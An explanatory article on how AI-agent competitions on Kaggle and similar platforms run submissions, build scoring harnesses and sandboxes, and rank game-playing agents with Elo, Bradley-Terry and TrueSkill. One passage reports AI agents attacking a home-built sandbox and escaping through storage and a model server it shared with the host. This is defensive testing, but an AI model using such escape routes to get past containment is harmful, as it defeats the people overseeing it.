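# Online competitions for AI agents: how platforms such as Kaggle score submitted agents, rank them live and shape what competitors do

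## What is a hosted AI competition, and how did the format come to be used for agents?

In a hosted AI competition, an organiser sets a problem, accepts attempts from the public until a deadline, scores every attempt by the same rule and publishes a ranking. Staff at Kaggle, the largest platform for such contests, define it similarly in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), adding that the teams work independently and in parallel. For years, entrants mostly competed to predict things, such as the value of a house. Hosts have since extended the format to agents, which are programs that take in a situation, choose an action, observe the result and choose again until the task is over.

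Suppose a railway company wants an agent, in this case a program that settles refund claims for late trains. The agent reads a passenger's claim, looks up when the train arrived, may ask for a missing ticket number, and then pays a sum or refuses. The company hires a platform, called the host, to set the tasks, run the scoring and publish the ranking. The host gathers 200 old claims whose correct outcome it knows and keeps them hidden. It also writes a harness, the software that hands the agent each claim, gives it access to the arrival records and stops it after, say, twenty actions. The program a team sends in is its submission. Part of the host's system, called the scorer, runs the submission and counts the claims it settled correctly. That count is the score, and the leaderboard lists the teams in order of score.

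The host splits the 200 claims into a public set of 60 and a private set of 140. After each submission, a team sees its score on the public set, which decides its place on the public leaderboard while the competition is open. Team Ash settles 45 of the 60 correctly (75%) and leads Team Birch, which settles 42 (70%). After the deadline, the host ranks everyone on the private set, on which no team has seen its score. Birch settles 98 of the 140 correctly (70%) and wins, while Ash settles 91 (65%). Ash may have been lucky with the public claims. Or it may have overfitted to the leaderboard by submitting thirty times and keeping each change that raised the public score, until its agent suited those 60 claims better than it suited refund claims in general. The host chooses the size of the split, and Google's guide to setting up a Kaggle competition describes a setting for how much of the answer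 file counts during the contest.

### Three formats

In an upload competition, the railway company would give every team the 200 claims without their outcomes. Teams would run their programs on their own computers and upload a file of 200 sums. The host mixes public and private claims so that no team knows which ones count towards which ranking. It controls little besides this mix, the answer key and the scoring rule, and it cannot see how a team produced its file. In *A peek inside DrivenData's code execution competitions*, Gibboni mentions TissueNet, a contest with so few test examples that a determined entrant could have labelled them by hand. DrivenData, the platform that ran it, would have caught this only when it reviewed the winners' code.

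Another reason uploads work poorly for agents is that what an agent sees at its fifth step depends on what it did in the first four, and a host cannot put every possible continuation in a downloadable file.

In a code competition, the team submits its program and the host runs it on data that no entrant sees. The host also controls the hardware, running time, software and network connection. *The Home of Data Science (for Science)?* (Reade, 2019), a set of slides by a Kaggle employee, describes the advantages Kaggle saw at the time. Limits on time and memory discourage entrants from combining dozens of models and put people with small budgets on more equal terms, and organisers can test on confidential data without releasing it. Sponsors can also require a solution they can use afterwards. Gibboni writes that the US weather and ocean agency NOAA needed a solution in Python, so DrivenData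 gave entrants a Python-only environment.

DrivenData and Kaggle both cut off internet access while they run submitted code, so that a program cannot send out the test data. This also prevents agents from calling a commercial language model over the internet. Any model an agent uses must therefore be included in the submission, and an agent built on a closed model cannot enter unless the host arranges access.

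In a simulation competition, submitted agents play games against each other. Kaggle's open-source library for these contests treats an agent as a function that receives an observation and returns an action. In its version of Connect Four, the observation is the board plus a number for the side the agent plays, and the action is the number of a column. The library passes the agents' moves to the game, works out the new position and repeats until the game, called an episode, is over. It treats a late answer, a crash or an illegal move as an error. The host sets the rules, time limits and pairings, but the difficulty depends on who else has entered, so an agent can start losing even if its code hasn't changed. Hosts therefore usually turn the results into a rating, a number estimated from wins and losses and used to predict how often one agent will beat another.

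### From rating films to examining agents

Machine-learning contests withheld test data before platforms such as Kaggle existed. *Academic competitions* (2023) names a feature selection challenge at the 2003 NeurIPS conference as one of the oldest to do so. The Netflix Prize made the practice famous. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to the first team whose predictions of customers' film ratings beat its own system's by 10 per cent, and it paid out in 2009. Netflix already split the hidden ratings in two, using one part for the public leaderboard and the other to choose the winner.

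Kaggle opened in April 2010 as a small site offering such contests as a service. It registered its millionth user in June 2017, a few months after Google bought it (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025, *Kaggle Chronicles*). By 2026 it had more than 30 million registered users, though many came for the courses, datasets and free computing rather than to compete.

Code competitions gradually replaced most upload competitions. Kaggle's *Reviewing 2018 and previewing 2019* (2019) counts eight contests in 2018, out of 52, in which entrants submitted code written in the site's own notebooks, although histories usually date the format to 2019. On 17 May 2019 Kaggle began running entrants' code when they submitted it, and DrivenData held its first code competition that November. Yao's *Stranded Credentials* (2026) counts 26 upload competitions and no code competitions in Kaggle's public archive for 2016, and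 3 upload competitions and 24 code competitions for 2024.

That count covers only the 460 contests that award medals, the badges Kaggle users show on their profiles. The archive holds 11,930 competitions, and many of the others are exercises that teachers set for their classes, so the figures describe Kaggle's flagship programme rather than the whole site. Still, the reversal is nearly complete, and ChatGPT did not cause it. Yao connects it with a concern, already present in the 2010s, about overfitting to public leaderboards.

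Games between submitted programs developed separately, from programming contests. Spector and Truell (2017) describe Halite, an online contest they ran in 2016 and 2017 around a multiplayer game designed for it. Kaggle later ran its own Halite competition, and Ishihara (2026), in *Agent 時代の Kaggle 展望* ("Prospects for Kaggle in the age of agents"), dates the site's first simulation competitions to about 2020. The early entries were hand-written strategies or programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

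In August 2025, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced Kaggle Game Arena, in which the players are general-purpose language models. It opened with a chess exhibition between eight leading models, and a separate, much longer series of games was to determine the ranking. Google said it used games because models were nearing 100% on some fixed tests and might have memorised the answers to others, whereas a game gets harder as the opponents improve. *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* (Kang and Aaron, 2026) explains that Game Arena reuses the machinery Kaggle had built for simulation competitions. In Game Arena, however, Kaggle's staff connect the models, write the harness and refine the prompts, and members of the public do not submit players.

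*Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle* (Aaron and Risdal, 2026), published on 14 January 2026, announced a feature that gave the public a new role, writing the tests. A user writes a task, which can be as small as a riddle and a check on the reply. In one Kaggle demonstration, the model is asked what gets wetter as it dries, and it passes if its answer contains the word "towel". The user groups tasks into a benchmark, runs it on models that Kaggle supplies free up to a quota, and gets a leaderboard. Kang and Aaron describe a wastewater engineer in Turkey with twenty years' experience who, after fatal accidents in the industry there, used professional knowledge to build a benchmark to see whether AI could help prevent more. *Kaggle is making AI benchmark creation effortless* (Kang and Wang, 2026) reports that users had created over 10,000 tasks by June 2026. That figure reflects enthusiasm,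 but it doesn't show how many of the tasks separate a good model from a bad one.

Kaggle's standardised agent exams, also from 2026, come closest to letting anyone enter an agent. The owner pastes one line into the agent, which then follows Kaggle's instructions to register over the internet without a Kaggle account, collect 16 questions and send back all the answers within 30 minutes. The agent receives a score and can appear on a public leaderboard. Kang and Aaron reported over 500 agents in the first week. They had in mind people who give a home-made agent control of an inbox or a shopping account without testing it first. However, they presented the exams as an experiment, and exams aimed at safety as a proposal.

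An agent exam is an upload competition in which the agent does the uploading. The agent runs on its owner's machine, and Kaggle receives only the answers. The names of the model and the harness are whatever the agent entered when it registered. Kaggle therefore has much less control over an agent exam than over an ordinary code competition.

### Other platforms, and arenas that run on votes

Several other platforms run submitted programs, and they differ mainly in who organises the contests and who pays for the computing. EvalAI is open-source software for research challenges. CloudCV's *EvalAI Documentation* (2025) describes both plain uploads and agents submitted as Docker images, which package a program with all the software it needs. EvalAI runs these agents in a test environment, and organisers with heavy computing needs can attach their own machines. *Codabench* (2021) describes the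 same option on Codabench, which is also open source and free to use. Codabench has replaced CodaLab, which stopped processing submissions on 20 January 2026, and it hosted 519 new public competitions in 2025. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which opened on Codabench on 1 September 2026, invited code that predicts whether an AI system answered a given question correctly. The platform runs this code on recorded answers that have never been released.

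AIcrowd has hosted many contests for agents that learn to act in games and simulators. The *Challenge rules* for its car-racing challenge define an entry as a code repository with the agent's source, any model weights and a specification of the software it runs on. In a 2020 contest that OpenAI organised with AIcrowd and others, the hosts tested agents in 16 game environments open to anyone for practice and four secret ones made for the contest. DrivenData, which works largely with public bodies and charities, offered €25,000 in its 2026 *DaT Parkinson's Challenge* for models that sort brain scans into normal and abnormal.

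An arena based on user votes differs from a hosted competition, although its leaderboard looks much the same. On LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, receives answers from two models and votes for the better one, and the site builds its ranking from the votes. There is no answer key, and the host does not run submitted programs through a common set of tasks. Sculley and colleagues credit the method with a constant supply of fresh questions, but point out that it needs a great many votes, that its results depend on who votes, and that it fails on work that takes specialist knowledge or days to check. In the railway example, a visitor could say which of two refund letters reads better, but could not know whether the agent paid the right sum, because that depends on when the train came in.

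### Why organisers choose a competition over a fixed benchmark

An organiser could instead publish the 200 claims with their answers as a benchmark for anyone to use. But language models learn from text on the internet, which would then include the answers. Sculley and colleagues propose treating a test as leaked once someone shares it online or sends it to an outside model. They have an interest in that conclusion, since Kaggle sells hosted competitions as the alternative, but their evidence is also awkward for Kaggle, because every major language model they had tried showed detailed knowledge of the site's own standard test sets.

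A competition lets the host test all entrants at the same time on new material that is used only once. An international team of mathematicians wrote new problems for the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a Kaggle contest in mathematical reasoning. The Konwinski Prize, for programs that repair software, went further by freezing the entries for three months and then testing them on faults that people had reported in the meantime. Entrants can still sometimes find hidden answers. In a contest to find artificial "alien" signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had processed the files one class at a time, so entrants could work out the right answers from the timestamps.

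Organisers also get a lot of work from strangers. A 2023 contest on predicting the functions of proteins drew 1,625 teams. In another, on how fast mRNA vaccines degrade, entrants improved on the best existing predictions by 25% in four weeks. Sculley and colleagues add that when Kaggle's staff combine the top submissions, they get little or no further gain, which would mean that the entrants had already found nearly all the useful information in the data. They publish no figures for this, so it is best read as a report of their experience running many contests.

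Developers also tend to run a fixed benchmark themselves, each with its own settings, and those settings affect the results. Kang and Aaron recount that after Kaggle published a benchmark with one AI lab, a competing lab objected, reran the test and reported much better results for its own model. The competing lab had switched on compaction, a feature that condenses a long working history so that the model can carry on, while Kaggle had left it off for every model. Both sets of results could be accurate, but they were for different systems. In a code competition, everyone uses the same harness and limits, so such disputes are less likely.

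The organiser gives up repeatability, because outsiders cannot rerun a test that has to stay hidden. Sculley and colleagues accept this loss. They say that when the two goals conflict, ensuring that nobody could have prepared for the test matters more than making the result reproducible.

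## What happens to an agent after it is submitted?

An entrant in a code competition uploads an agent and later receives a score. The steps in between are easiest to follow in the Gemma 4 Developer Agent competition, which Google ran on Kaggle in 2026 for agents that repair software. Gemma 4 is a family of language models that anyone can download. A public starter notebook gives the scorer's configuration, and Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, measured how agents behave under that configuration on Kaggle's hardware and on a home-made copy of the scorer.

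### From upload to score

A team in this competition uploads a bundle, which is a folder of configuration files, and the host supplies the model. The files name the agent or agents and set their prompts, tools and limits, and how random the model's word choices are. In one of Nguyen's bundles, the first agent could only pass the task to a second agent, which wrote the code, and restart that agent if it stopped early. In an earlier version, the first agent could also submit, and it sometimes handed in nothing after the second agent had stopped on a badly formed command.

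The scorer loads the bundle into the competition's harness and starts the model on a server with four Nvidia L4 GPUs. The server takes 337 seconds to start with the 31-billion-parameter model, and this time counts toward the scorer's 12-hour limit for the whole run.

The agent then works through the hidden tasks one after another. Each task consists of an issue (a report of a fault or a missing feature) from a public Python project and a snapshot of the project's code. Suppose the issue is that a calendar library rejects 29 February. The harness puts a copy of the library in a sandbox, an enclosed environment where the agent can read files, change them and run commands without affecting the rest of the machine. The model receives the issue and outputs a command, such as a search for the word "leap". The harness runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation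 back to the model. Once the conversation reaches 14,336 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the harness replaces the older part with a summary.

The agent continues until it submits a patch, a set of changes to the code, or reaches a limit. The scorer applies the patch and runs tests that the agent has never seen. The task counts as solved only if the tests pass, so a nearly correct patch scores the same as an empty one. The public leaderboard is based on 58 of the hidden tasks and shows the share solved. Each team can submit once a day.

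The tests can be faulty, so someone has to check each task before using it to compare agents. Nguyen checked 580 practice tasks that another entrant had compiled in the competition's format, and graded each one twice, once with the known fix and once with the code unchanged. The known fix always passed. The unchanged code also passed on one task, so an agent that did nothing would have earned a point there. Nguyen removed that task.

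### Queues, workers and running times

*Online Submission and Evaluation System Design for Competition Operations* (Chen, Harabor and colleagues, 2025) describes how two smaller contests process submissions. When a participant presses the submit button, the website adds an entry to a database. An evaluation server monitors the database, fetches the participant's code, records the exact version and passes the job to a computing unit, or worker. If every worker is busy, the job waits in a queue. The worker runs the code in a Docker container with limits on processor time, memory, disk space and internet access, then sends the results to the database, and the leaderboard displays them.

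EvalAI works in much the same way. A worker fetches the entrant's container image, the test environment and a snapshot of the model, then starts a new container for the evaluation. CloudCV preloads the challenge's code and data into the workers' memory and splits the test data into chunks that several processor cores score at once. It reports that these steps sometimes cut evaluation time by a factor of ten.

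The number of workers a host needs varies from day to day. The League of Robot Runners, a contest in coordinating large teams of robots, received nine submissions a day on average but 35 on its busiest day. Chen and colleagues let the system rent more machines as the queue grew, up to twelve.

Programs that share a computer slow each other down by unpredictable amounts, which is a problem when speed is part of the score. Chen and colleagues faced this in the Grid-Based Path Planning Competition, where programs look for routes across maps and the leaderboard lists their running times. Entrants may prepare data about a map beforehand. This can take a long time but does not need exact timing, so the organisers run several of these jobs side by side. Each program then queues for a separate, powerful machine that runs one timed job at a time. For student assignments in a university course, where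 exact times mattered less, the same system ran as many jobs in parallel as the computer had processors.

The Gemma scorer also handles its tasks one at a time, but an agent can still slow itself down by making several calls to the model at once. In Nguyen's measurements, the 31B model wrote each reply nearly a fifth more slowly when handling four requests at once than when handling one.

### A trial run before the scored run

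The ARC Prize, a contest backed by a foundation of the same name, separates checking an agent from scoring it. In its 2026 track for agents, described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, the agents play unfamiliar games without instructions. Entrants edit a single Python file in the foundation's starter kit. The file has two functions, one that chooses the next action and one that tells the agent when to stop. The supplied version plays at random, and ARC Prize warns entrants to expect it to score zero.

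A command turns the file into a notebook, a document whose code Kaggle can run, and uploads it. Kaggle runs the notebook once to check that it finishes without errors. If the entrant then presses "Submit to Competition", Kaggle runs it again on the hidden games and posts the score. Only the second run uses up a daily submission, so an entrant whose first run fails because of a misspelt file name can fix it without waiting until the next day. An agent that passes the first run can still fail on a hidden game that lasts longer or behaves differently.

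When an agent fails on hidden tasks, the most useful evidence of why is a log that might also reveal the tasks. Chen and colleagues address this in the path-planning contest by running each submission first on debugging tasks that resemble the scored ones. Entrants can read all the output from the debugging tasks but none from the scored tasks. Those who still can't find the problem can ask the organisers, who can read the hidden logs.

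### What the restrictions are for

Blocking the internet keeps test data from leaking and stops agents from using online commercial models. In a software contest, it also stops an agent from looking up the answer, since the projects are public and their developers may have posted the real fix online. The ARC Prize also blocks the internet because it wants entrants' methods to be open. Its rules require entrants to publish their solutions before they receive official scores on the private set.

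Reki, an agent that came second at the ARC-AGI-3 track's first milestone, worked within these rules by running Gemma 4 31B on Kaggle's own machine. According to ARC Prize, the agent gave the model recent views of the game as labelled pictures, and the model returned a description of what had changed, a short plan and the next one to four actions. Hand-written rules steered the agent's exploratory clicks towards small, unusually coloured shapes that looked like buttons. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the contest's winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% and that all the winning solutions can run offline.

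The Gemma competition also restricts the model. If everyone uses the same one, differences between teams should come from the prompts, the tools and the way the agents divide the work. Teams still have some choice, though. Nguyen submitted some bundles for the 31B model and others for E4B, a much smaller model eligible for a separate prize. Teams may also add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's behaviour, but the 31B model wrote 9 to 13 per cent more slowly with one in use.

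Fixed hardware matters most when a competition measures speed. In gemma-hf's *Efficient Gemma Challenge*, coding agents try to make the E4B model produce as many tokens per second as possible without making it worse. All entries run on the same type of GPU, since a faster one would raise the speed without any improvement in the software. Other hosts offer a limited choice of hardware. ARC-AGI-3 entrants can pick a machine without a GPU, one with two older GPUs, one with a single older GPU that has more memory, or a much more powerful machine that Kaggle reserves for this contest.

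A broken program may never stop by itself and could block the queue, so Chen and colleagues' server ends any job that runs past its time limit. Time limits also keep costs predictable when jobs need expensive machines. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, which runs on Codabench, asks entrants to work out whether a language model that solved a maths problem would still succeed if the problem were changed slightly. It allows one hour per problem on a machine with eight GPUs (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*).

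Submission limits save money too. A single entry in the Gemma competition can occupy four GPUs for 12 hours, so a hundred teams submitting one a day could use 4,800 GPU-hours daily. The limits also restrict how much entrants can learn about the hidden tasks from their scores, and Štefánik and colleagues list them among their defences against cheating and overfitting. But honest entrants also learn less about their own agents. In the Gemma competition, identical submissions can receive different scores, so one score a day is a poor guide to whether a small change has helped.

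### How the clock and the harness affect the score

Nguyen found that the 31B model, running on four L4 GPUs, generates 38.1 tokens per second in a short conversation and about 35 in a long one. A 1,000-token reply therefore takes around half a minute. The model processes input at roughly 1,500 tokens per second, and the server can reuse text it has already processed.

A widely used public bundle gives its agent eight minutes and 28 tool calls per task. At 35 tokens per second, the model can write at most about 17,000 tokens in that time, and fewer if the agent also runs commands. Teams set the eight-minute limit themselves, but the 12-hour limit forces them to set some limit per task. After the server has started, there is time for at most 89 eight-minute tasks. An agent that spends half an hour on a hard issue may solve it but leave no time for several easier ones at the end.

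The time limit matters for the 31B model. When Nguyen imitated the scorer's speed on a rented machine, the limit ended 12.6% of the model's runs on the development tasks. A bundle could therefore solve more tasks just by wasting less time. One of Nguyen's designs averaged 254 seconds per task, against 303 for the public bundle, because it never summarised its history. It solved 20 of 30 tasks and the public bundle solved 17, though a gap of three tasks could easily be luck. A later version with a rewritten prompt and a shorter time limit solved only 15 and ran out of time on 11. Nguyen ran that version separately and had changed two things at once, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from the time limit.

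E4B writes 105.8 tokens per second, and on Nguyen's workstation the time limit ended just 0.3% of its runs. In 93% of its failed runs, it submitted a patch that the tests rejected, typically after about a minute and a half, so more time would hardly have helped. E4B also offered little advantage over the larger 31B model. Across 26 tasks that Nguyen tried with both models, the agents spent 496 seconds of working time per solved run with E4B and 589 with the 31B model, and E4B solved no task that the larger model failed to solve.

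Faster GPUs would thus help some Gemma entries far more than others and could change their ranking. The leaderboard shows how well each bundle works at the speed of four L4s. That is a sensible measure if the agent will run on similar machines, but it is weaker evidence of what the agent could do with more time.

A very fast entry leaves time to run a second solver. The ARC Prize's other competition for programs, ARC-AGI-2, uses static puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe their entry, a solver with no neural network that finished all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes on Kaggle's hardware. They used the remaining time to also run the previous year's winning neural solver, and the combination scored 31.53%.

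The harness can affect an agent's score as much as the hardware does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score roughly tripled when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's. OpenAI had reason to prefer the higher score, but the official result had missed something its model could do. These tests were of commercial models outside the Kaggle contest, where entrants write this part of the agent themselves.

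Since then, reports have tended to name the harness along with the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 62.7% with the foundation's "Standard harness", which lets a model select notes to carry forward. The later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, but Faisal reports that it needed a special test set-up.

### Building a scorer at home

With one noisy score a day, a team has to do most of its testing on its own copy of the scorer. Testing this way can also be faster. Nguyen completed about 35 runs an hour on a Kaggle machine with four L4 GPUs, while a workstation with a single newer GPU, running eight jobs at once, completed about 250 an hour with E4B.

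A team that does this takes on the host's security problem, because its computer will now run commands written by a language model. Nguyen's first set-up had no sandbox. AI agents then built one and revised it through seven versions, while separate AI agents attacked it. Each version passed all of its builders' scripted escape tests, yet the early ones had nine serious weaknesses between them. The successful attacks used what the host machine shared with the container, such as storage and the model server, and none broke through the container itself. The final version withstood all 200 scripted tests, and the attackers found only minor faults in it.

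Nguyen did not test Kaggle's sandbox, but any host has to share something with the programs it runs, if only to give them a task and collect the answer. Tests in which no program escapes are weak evidence that this sharing is safe. Chen and colleagues take a similar view of their own system and do not rely on isolation alone; they also read the leading entrants' code after the contest.

A home-made scorer can also be wrong without anyone noticing. A language model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with labels marking which parts came from the user, the model and its tools. The agent framework in Nguyen's first set-up chose the label for tool results based on the model's name. The name contained "gemma4", so the framework used a different label from the one the real scorer used. Nothing crashed, and the agent read files, wrote patches and received scores as usual.

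A team looking only at its scores would also have had no reason to suspect a fault. The faulty copy solved 3 of 24 tasks in one run and 5 in another, and the same agent solved 4 in both of its Kaggle runs. To confirm the fault, Nguyen rebuilt the prompts with each label and compared their lengths with the server's token counts. The lengths matched for 106 of 114 calls with the wrong label and for none with the right one.

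Other mismatches are just as easy to miss. For example, the same framework stores the model's earlier reasoning in one field, but the server reads only a field with a different name. The competition's harness fills in both. A team that connects the framework to the server without the harness may be testing an agent that loses its earlier reasoning at every step.

Nguyen then measured how much such differences matter for E4B by comparing five versions of the set-up: one that matched the scorer, one with the wrong label, one without the earlier reasoning, one with different handling of long histories and one with a different template for laying out the conversation. Each version attempted 231 tasks four times, for a total of 4,620 runs. None of the other four solved a detectably different share of tasks from the version that matched the scorer. The largest estimated change was a loss of 2.1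 percentage points without the earlier reasoning, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 0.4.

The agent did take longer without the reasoning. It averaged 137 seconds per task instead of 78, and it reached its five-minute limit without solving the task in 11.5% of runs instead of 1.8%. Nguyen did not repeat the experiment with the 31B model, which is already short of time and might lose more. The result for E4B also differs sharply from OpenAI's on ARC-AGI-3, where keeping the reasoning was one of the two changes that tripled the score. Perhaps an agent depends more on its earlier reasoning when it plays unfamiliar games, or a small model's reasoning is less worth keeping.

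Hosts can make it easier for entrants to build faithful copies of the scoring setup. Štefánik and colleagues release scoring code that matches the code on their servers, and Chen and colleagues give entrants a script that builds the same container. ARC Prize tells entrants that an agent that works locally will work on Kaggle, because both use the same game engine. That holds for the games' rules, but the engine does not reproduce the speed of Kaggle's machines or the hidden games. In the Gemma competition, the harness has an option to hide the test-running tools from the agent, and Nguyen could not find out whether the real scorer uses it. Two bundles tested both ways solved at least as many tasks with the tools hidden.

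Even an exact copy would not predict leaderboard scores unless its tasks were like the hidden ones. Two of Nguyen's 31B entries solved 54% and 53% of the development tasks locally but scored 0.12 and 0.18 on Kaggle. An E4B entry solved 20% of a different set of practice tasks but scored 0.06 on Kaggle. Nguyen did not establish the cause, though the hidden tasks may be harder. A team can still use its copy to compare two versions of an agent on the same tasks, as long as it does not treat the percentages as a forecast of its public score.

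## How are agents ranked when they play against each other?

In a contest like Google's Gemma competition, every agent faces the same hidden tasks, so the host can rank teams by the share they solve. In a game, the difficulty depends on the opponent, so an agent that wins 80% of its games against beginners may be weaker than one that wins half its games against the leaders. Average scores would be fair if every agent played every other equally often, but that would take a huge number of games when hundreds of programs enter and new ones arrive every day. Hosts therefore use ratings, which take into account who played whom.

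### Turning results into ratings

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives each agent a positive number called its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Suppose A wins 30 of 40 games against B, and B wins 30 of 40 against C. Strengths of 9 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly, since 9/(9 + 3) and 3/(3 + 1) are both 75%. A and C have never met, but the model predicts that A would win 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of their games. Real results rarely fit exactly, so a computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded results most likely. Hosts usually count a draw as half a win.

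Most leaderboards convert strengths to the Elo scale, named after Arpad Elo, who designed a rating system for chess players. The rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, so an agent three times as strong as another is 191 points ahead, and one ten times as strong is 400 points ahead. The formula then becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

Only the difference between the ratings matters. Adding 1,000 points to everyone would change no prediction.

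Elo's own method adjusts two ratings after each game instead of refitting all of them:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The expected result comes from the formula above, and K sets the size of the rating changes. Suppose A is rated 1,600, B is rated 1,400 and K is 32. A's expected result is 0.76. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.24, or about 8 points, and B loses the same number. If B wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, because the result was more surprising.

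Elo updates take little compute and suit human players, whose skill changes over time. But the ratings depend on the order of the games, and recent results count for more. A submitted program usually doesn't improve as it plays, so there is little reason to give its earlier games less weight. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the games at once gives ratings that don't depend on their order.

### TrueSkill and the uncertainty of newcomers

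With a fixed K, Elo updates an agent's rating the same way whether it has played three games or three thousand. TrueSkill, which Microsoft Research developed for players on Xbox Live, stores both a mean, which is the best estimate of a player's skill, and an uncertainty. In an example from the documentation of a TrueSkill software package, both players start their first match with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.333. TrueSkill gives a 95% probability that a player's skill lies within two uncertainties of the mean, which is about 8 to 42 for a newcomer.

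When one newcomer beats another, the winner's mean rises from 25 to 29.396 and the loser's falls to 20.604. Both uncertainties fall to 7.171. If they draw, both means stay at 25, but the uncertainties fall further, to 6.458, because a draw suggests that the two players are close, while a win shows only that one is probably better.

How much a player's rating changes depends on how surprising the result was and how uncertain the rating was. With the same settings, a newcomer who beat an established player with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 1 would gain about 5.7 points. The established player would lose less than 0.1, because that player's rating is already based on plenty of evidence.

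TrueSkill leaderboards usually rank players by a cautious estimate, the mean minus three times the uncertainty. A newcomer starts at 0, because the mean and three times the uncertainty are both 25. After a first match between two newcomers, the winner has 7.9 and the loser −0.9, or both have 5.6 if they draw. A player can therefore climb without improving, because the uncertainty falls as they play more games. For the same reason, a strong agent that enters late starts far below its eventual place.

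Microsoft Research estimates that ranking players in a two-player game takes at least 12 games per player, and perhaps three times as many. The estimate comes from information theory. Putting n players in order takes roughly n × log₂(n) yes-or-no answers. Each game gives at most one answer and involves two players, so each player needs about 2 × log₂(n) games, which is 12 for a field of 64. The actual number is higher because the better player sometimes loses.

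TrueSkill also handles teams and games with many players, which Elo's method does not. According to *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021), the programming-contest sites Codeforces and TopCoder use their own extensions of Elo, which keep its simple style of formula but can rate all the contestants in a contest at once.

### Life on a live ladder

A live ladder is a leaderboard whose ratings change as agents keep playing. The Pokémon Trading Card Game AI Battle Challenge, held on Kaggle in 2026, used one for its first round. Each team built a 60-card deck and wrote an agent to play it. According to Matsuo Institute's *PTCGABC cabt Engine Documentation*, an agent can see its own hand but only the number of cards in its opponent's. The agent chooses from a list of legal options, and the game engine carries out the choice.

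The Pokémon competition's rules allowed each team five submissions a day from 16 June to 17 August. On a ladder, a new submission normally begins with a validation game, for instance against a copy of itself, so that the host can reject a crashing program before it affects anyone's rating. The agent then joins the pool. The competitor cosmiccreature recalls in *Cosmic's PTCG Competition #1/?* that new agents entered the league immediately and played roughly 20 to 50 games every 24 hours. Each agent had ten minutes of thinking time per match and lost if it ran out.

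The Pokémon site describes the rating system only as Kaggle's own and gives no formula. Battlesnake, a site where programs steer snakes around a grid and try to outlast each other, explains its ranking system in more detail. Every snake starts with the same TrueSkill mean and uncertainty. Once a day, the site runs a series of games lasting six to ten hours. It tries to give each snake the same number of games, mostly against snakes of similar rank, and updates the ratings after each game. The leaderboard shows a cautious estimate of skill, converted to a number between 0 and 10,000 because a rating such as −11.483 would confuse most newcomers.

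Ladders pair similar agents because close games are more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information from a game is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is one side's chance of winning. A game between equals gives about five times as much information as one that the favourite has a 95% chance of winning. TrueSkill's measure of match quality, based on the chance of a draw, also takes uncertainty into account. Two newcomers with equal mean ratings get only 0.447 out of 1, because their true skills may be far apart, while two established players with equal means and uncertainties of 1 would get about 0.97. But a leading agent seldom meets the lower half of the field, so the ladder may not reveal a weakness against some unusual strategy there.

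When submissions close, the newest agents have played the fewest games. The Pokémon organisers therefore let play continue for about two weeks before they fixed the ranking. At 20 to 50 games a day, that would add 280 to 700 games per agent. Another snake contest, Battlesnake Blackout, instead planned a separate tournament after a three-week first phase in July 2026, according to the schedule in IEEE Conference on Games' *Competitions*.

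The Pokémon ladder had no prize money of its own. According to Pokémon's *FAQ*, the first-round prizes of $30,000 each went to the eight teams that wrote the best reports on how they had designed their agents. The judges considered each team's ladder results, the idea behind its deck and how reliably its agent ran. These teams also qualified for a final with a first prize of $50,000.

### Game Arena's scheduled matches

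Kaggle Game Arena schedules its matches between language models centrally. At the launch in August 2025, Google promised over a hundred matches between every pair of models, but the published numbers are lower. Kaggle's organisers, quoted in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*, reported 40 or more per pair for the first round of chess. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also reports 40 chess games per pair, 20 with each colour, for a group of models chosen in February 2026.

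In poker, each pair of models played 20,000 hands. The host dealt every sequence of cards twice and swapped the models' seats, so each model also played the other's hands. This removes much, but not all, of the luck of the deal.

The arena has since stopped giving every pair the same number of games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler that repeatedly fits a Bradley-Terry model and calculates a confidence level for which model in each pair is stronger. A pair keeps its full quota of games until that confidence passes 95%, and then the quota shrinks, slowly at first. A quota of 100 games falls to 78 at 98% confidence and to 48 at 99%. If later results reduce the confidence, the quota grows again.

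Chess is still limited to 40 games per pair, but the average pair has played only about 12. Across all the games, pairs within 40 rating points of each other played 95.6% of their quota, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5%. To check the method, Plomecka and colleagues replayed an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played 6,120 games. The scheduler found the same top five models every time using 1,462 of those games. Spreading the same number of games evenly found them in only 54.5% of runs. Chess was the only game for which they had the budget to make this comparison with a full set of real games.

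Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced two games to join chess in the arena: poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them. The combined ranking of November 2026 leaves out Werewolf and covers ten games:

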